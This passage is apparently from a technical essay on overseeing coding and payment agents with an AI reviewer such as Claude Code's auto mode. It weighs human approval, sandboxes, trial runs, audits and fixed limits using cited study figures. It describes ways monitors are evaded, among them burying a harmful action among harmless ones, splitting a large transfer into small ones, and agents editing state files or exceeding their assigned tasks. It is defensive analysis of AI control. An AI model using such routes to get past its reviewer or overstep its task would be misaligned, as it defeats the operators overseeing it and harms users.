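An operator with several checks can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the checks err independently. In Yang's test, Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of harmful actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. If false alarms are rare, approval from both models therefore cuts the odds that an action is harmful by a factor of about 19. Multiplying their separate ratios would give a factor of about 90.

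### Holding or escalating a flagged action

The simplest use of a flag is to hold the action. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would flag about five in every 1,000 at the published rates. Most false alarms lead to a retry and take no human time, because the agent usually finds another way. Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

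Holding an action can do harm when the action is meant to fix a problem, as when the reviewer blocked an agent that was trying to stop hostile code. Operators should keep a way to stop processes without a verdict from the reviewer.

Escalation also uses up people's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action behind many harmless ones. The simulated person judged perfectly for the first 25 escalations, then became two percentage points less reliable with each one, down to a floor of 20%. A guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let the harmful one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped it every time until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. These results follow directly from the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan did not measure in people.

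### What people catch

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

| | People caught | People missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode caught | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode missed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
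| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught, but only about 5% of those it missed (95% interval roughly 2% to 11%), where a second check mattered most. The phi coefficient between the two sets of misses is only 0.09, but it cannot exceed 0.14 when auto mode misses 11% of commands and people miss 86%. If people saw only a few different commands, one hard command could account for the difference in their catch rates.

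The same counts show what different ways of combining people and auto mode would have achieved:

| Rule | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|
| People decide alone | 143 (13.6%) |
| Auto mode decides alone | 937 (89.0%) |
| An objection from either is enough | 943 (89.6%) |
| People decide about auto mode's flags and can overrule them | 137 (13.0%) |

People would have stopped six more commands if they had been asked about every command that auto mode passed. But if they had been allowed to overrule auto mode's flags, and had treated flagged commands like any other prompt, they would have released 800 of them.

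Users might take more care over a rare prompt that explains the reviewer's objection. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans and modifying proposed actions among alternatives to prompts that people can only approve or reject.

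Fewer prompts may not be enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. In one group, a model allowed eight actions by itself and escalated the other ten, including all seven that went too far. People approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in a group that decided on all 18. Some of the actions were mild, such as phoning an airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have wanted them.

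Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than developers at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study while making auto mode the default. A model trained to spot danger also probably does best on clearly dangerous commands.

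The study does support the idea of fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But they were already poor reviewers at the start, when they missed about five out of six, whereas the reviewer in Turan's simulation is perfect when fresh.

### Getting more evidence

A flag can also trigger a closer look at what the action would do. People and models both struggle to judge a command when they can't see its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of the 290 reports it examined partly to approval prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

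*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command in an isolated workspace, without network access, before the reviewer decides. The system takes a snapshot of the workspace before running the command, then gives the reviewer a short report of the files the command changed, the connections it attempted and any passwords it read. If the reviewer objects, the system restores the snapshot.

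The test used 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin. The request and the command were identical in both, but in the twin the program that the command ran was harmless. Without a report of the command's effects in a trial run, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them and 84.3% of the harmful commands. When a model instead predicted the effects from the command and the files, the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, so it needed to know the command's real effects. The trial run added about half a second to an allowed command.

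More evidence does not make up for a weak reviewer. When the reviewer was a less capable model, the report cut false alarms from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3% of the dangerous tasks. A hostile program might also behave well during the trial and do its damage later, and the tests included no attacker who adapted this way.

To save time, an operator could run trials only on actions the reviewer flags. This would remove false alarms but would not catch anything the reviewer missed. A fixed rule that requires a trial for certain commands, such as those that start a project's own scripts, would also cover actions the reviewer would have passed.

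The trial has to happen before the changes take effect. Wu and colleagues also tested a system that lets the command run and then shows the agent what changed. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

### Ranking cases for audit

Reviewers' scores can help auditors decide what to read first, including actions that have already run. Auto mode's two stages also produce a useful ranking. According to Anthropic, a quick first check missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second check reviews only the flagged calls, which lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%.

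About 60% of the reviewer's misses are therefore actions that the first check flagged and the second one cleared. Only about 8% of harmless calls fall into that group. An auditor who read that group first would find harmful actions roughly seven times as often as one who read passed actions at random. This estimate depends on about five actions, but an operator with both sets of verdicts could check it on their own data.

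The audit also needs a random sample of ordinary passes, or it will never find the harmful outputs that both stages missed. On its own, such a sample will find few of these. At the published rates, about one pass in 6,000 is harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

Severity matters as well as probability. Anthropic had a model grade each session that its safety systems had flagged, scoring from 0 to 10 both the harm done and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These grades are useful for deciding which sessions to read first, but they are weak evidence for comparing the modes. Users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work, and both groups exclude harm that Anthropic's systems never flagged. If the grading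 model misses the same harms as the reviewer, it will also understate the harm in auto mode.

### Recognising a campaign afterwards

A reviewer that is too weak to trust on a single case can still expose a series of attacks. Suppose a web domain appears in 1,000 actions. If all of them were harmless, the published false-alarm rate would produce about four flags, and about one such domain in 1,000 would get 12 or more by chance. If 40 of the actions were harmful and the reviewer missed 60% of those, the operator would see about 20 flags.

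The operator can group flags by what the cases share, such as a document, a software package or a user account. A cluster is a reason to investigate but not proof of an attack, because a harmless project can trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. Once staff confirm an attack, they should search the actions from the same source that the reviewer passed, since those probably include the ones that did the damage.

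This method fails when every attempt exploits the same blind spot, because the reviewer may pass them all. It also cannot undo a payment or the theft of a password.

### Decisions that an approval should not settle

As a rule of thumb, the reviewer's approval can be enough on its own if the remaining chance of harm, multiplied by the damage, is less than the cost of another check. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 60% of harmful actions. An approved $4,000 transfer then has an expected loss of about $2.40, which is less than a human check would cost. For deleting a database worth $10 million, the expected loss is about $6,000, which justifies an hour of human review.

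On this reasoning, an approval alone should not release:

- irreversible changes to important data or production systems
- large payments, or payments to a new account
- publication of confidential material
- new permissions for an agent, or changes to the reviewer's own instructions

Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's history. The person who confirms an action should therefore see exactly what it will affect and confirm that target by name. For the invoice with a new bank account, someone should call the supplier on a number already on file.

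A reviewer's approval of every action in a series should not settle whether the series as a whole is acceptable. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside that action. For example, a reviewer might approve ten $1,000 transfers when it would have stopped a single transfer of $10,000.

### Limits that hold whatever the reviewer decides

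Fixed limits restrict the damage when both models fail. If ordinary code allows an agent to pay only accounts in the supplier record, up to $5,000 a day, then no text can make the agent send more or pay anyone else, provided the agent cannot change the limit or the record. The daily cap would stop the series of $1,000 transfers after the fifth, because it counts the total. For a coding agent, equivalent limits are a sandbox with restricted network access and an account that holds no production passwords.

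Isolation can also spare people's attention. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic, that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This arrangement protects the user only if the sandbox is configured correctly.

Limits have to cover every route to the same effect. In Ji and colleagues' test, the reviewer never saw 36.8% of the actions that changed something, because Claude Code allows edits to project files without a review. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often edited the files that stored a system's state. Counting the unreviewed actions raised the miss rate from 70.3% to 81.0%.

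A limit is also not fixed if a model decides what it covers. Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories such as spending or deleting, so that a user could forbid a whole category. The system failed to stop 14% of the tools in forbidden categories. Users may also not set firm limits themselves. Given the choice between "allow", "ask" and "never", participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Operators should therefore set the most important limits.

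*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, July 2026) puts the authority to act entirely outside the model. Ordinary code gives every input a trust level based on its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web content. Anything derived from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels. The code allows an action only if the inputs that control it have a high enough level, so a web page cannot authorise an action however it is worded.

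Shkolnikov checked all 8,729 possible input configurations up to a certain size, found no violation, and extended the result to larger ones with a proof. The system still depends on a model to resist misleading text, and for this there is only a measured rate, not a proof. It resisted 94% of a fixed set of injections. When attackers adapted, it resisted 87% across 30 scenarios, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

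The guarantee assumes that the operator labels the sources correctly and that the code is secure. It covers who can authorise an action, but apparently not whether every detail of the action is right. If a user asks for the invoices to be paid, the request authorises the transfer, but the account number could still come from a false invoice, so the supplier record and the spending cap would still be necessary.

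Shkolnikov also suggests a good role for a reviewer in such a system. The reviewer's verdict could lower an input's trust level but never raise it. A mistaken objection would then make the system somewhat less useful, but a mistaken approval would not change the fixed limits.

### Habitual approval, model review or a sandbox

Anthropic argues that an imperfect reviewer is better than the approval process people actually use. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, 62% have bypassed permissions or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. The tester study is better evidence than the approval rate, which is weak evidence alone because a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Anthropic has acted on this argument, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*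 (2026) lists auto mode as the built-in default on every plan.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) was unconvinced by AI-based protection against prompt injection because its results can vary between runs. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections. He also pointed out that auto mode allowed agents by default to install the packages a project declares, which would leave a user unprotected if one of those packages had been compromised.

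After Anthropic published its results in August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still objected to the 11% of dangerous commands it missed, and said he was more worried about planted instructions than about accidents. Later that month, after Rehberger's attack, he agreed with Rehberger that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. He has since worked on external sandboxes, in which the agent stays outside and only the code it executes runs inside.

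Anthropic seems to accept part of this. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the company told Rehberger that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort reviewer, and that isolation and network control are the real security boundary.

The two sides disagree about what the default should protect against and how much inconvenience that protection is worth, though neither defends habitual clicking or rejects sandboxes. Anthropic measures how much harm the average user suffers compared with what that user would otherwise have approved. Willison asks what a determined attacker could still achieve, and an average is little help in answering that. Anthropic also considers sandboxes hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and many tasks need network access.

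Anthropic has the better case on accidents, since no attacker selects them and a reviewer that stops most of them prevents most of the harm. But an attacker who finds one command in the 11% that the reviewer misses can use it repeatedly, so Willison's case is stronger for attacks. Running an adaptive attack on the same agent with a reviewer, with a sandbox, and with both would show how much protection each adds. The test would be more useful if it also measured how many ordinary tasks the agent could still complete.

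### Keeping, demoting or removing a reviewer

An operator can use the likelihood ratios to help decide how much authority to give a reviewer. The operator should calculate them from attacks not used to tune the reviewer, and judge them by the unfavourable end of their confidence intervals.

| Role | When it is justified |
|---|---|
| Keep: flags hold actions and passes release ordinary ones | The reviewer catches harmful actions that other checks miss, even under adaptive attack, and the harm that remains is small enough to accept |
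| Demote: flags hold actions or guide audits, but passes release nothing | Flags still raise the chance of harm substantially, but the miss rate under attack is high or unknown |
| Remove | Flags say almost nothing about harm, or the reviewer's false alarms use up attention that would catch more harm elsewhere |

An operator who reduces a reviewer's verdict to one signal among several needs another way to authorize actions, such as a rule layer or a person. Otherwise, staff will probably start treating a pass as permission again. Before removing a reviewer, the operator should check that the poor results apply to the system's own work. Auto mode's ratios were close to 1 on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous requests, but much better on Anthropic's examples.

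Any of these decisions can go out of date. The operator should repeat the test when the generator or reviewer changes, when someone edits the reviewer's instructions or inputs, when the agent gets a new tool, and when researchers publish an attack that works on a similar system. Providers sometimes change a model without notice, so a small regular test is also worthwhile.

For example, an operator could run 20 new attack cases each week and investigate if the reviewer misses eight or more. This would happen in only about 1% of weeks if the true miss rate were still 17%, and in about 98% of weeks if it had risen to 60%. A rise to 25% would trigger an investigation in only about 10% of weeks, so the operator should also add up the results over several weeks. Until the reviewer has passed a full test after a known change, its approvals should release only actions that the fixed limits already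 make safe.
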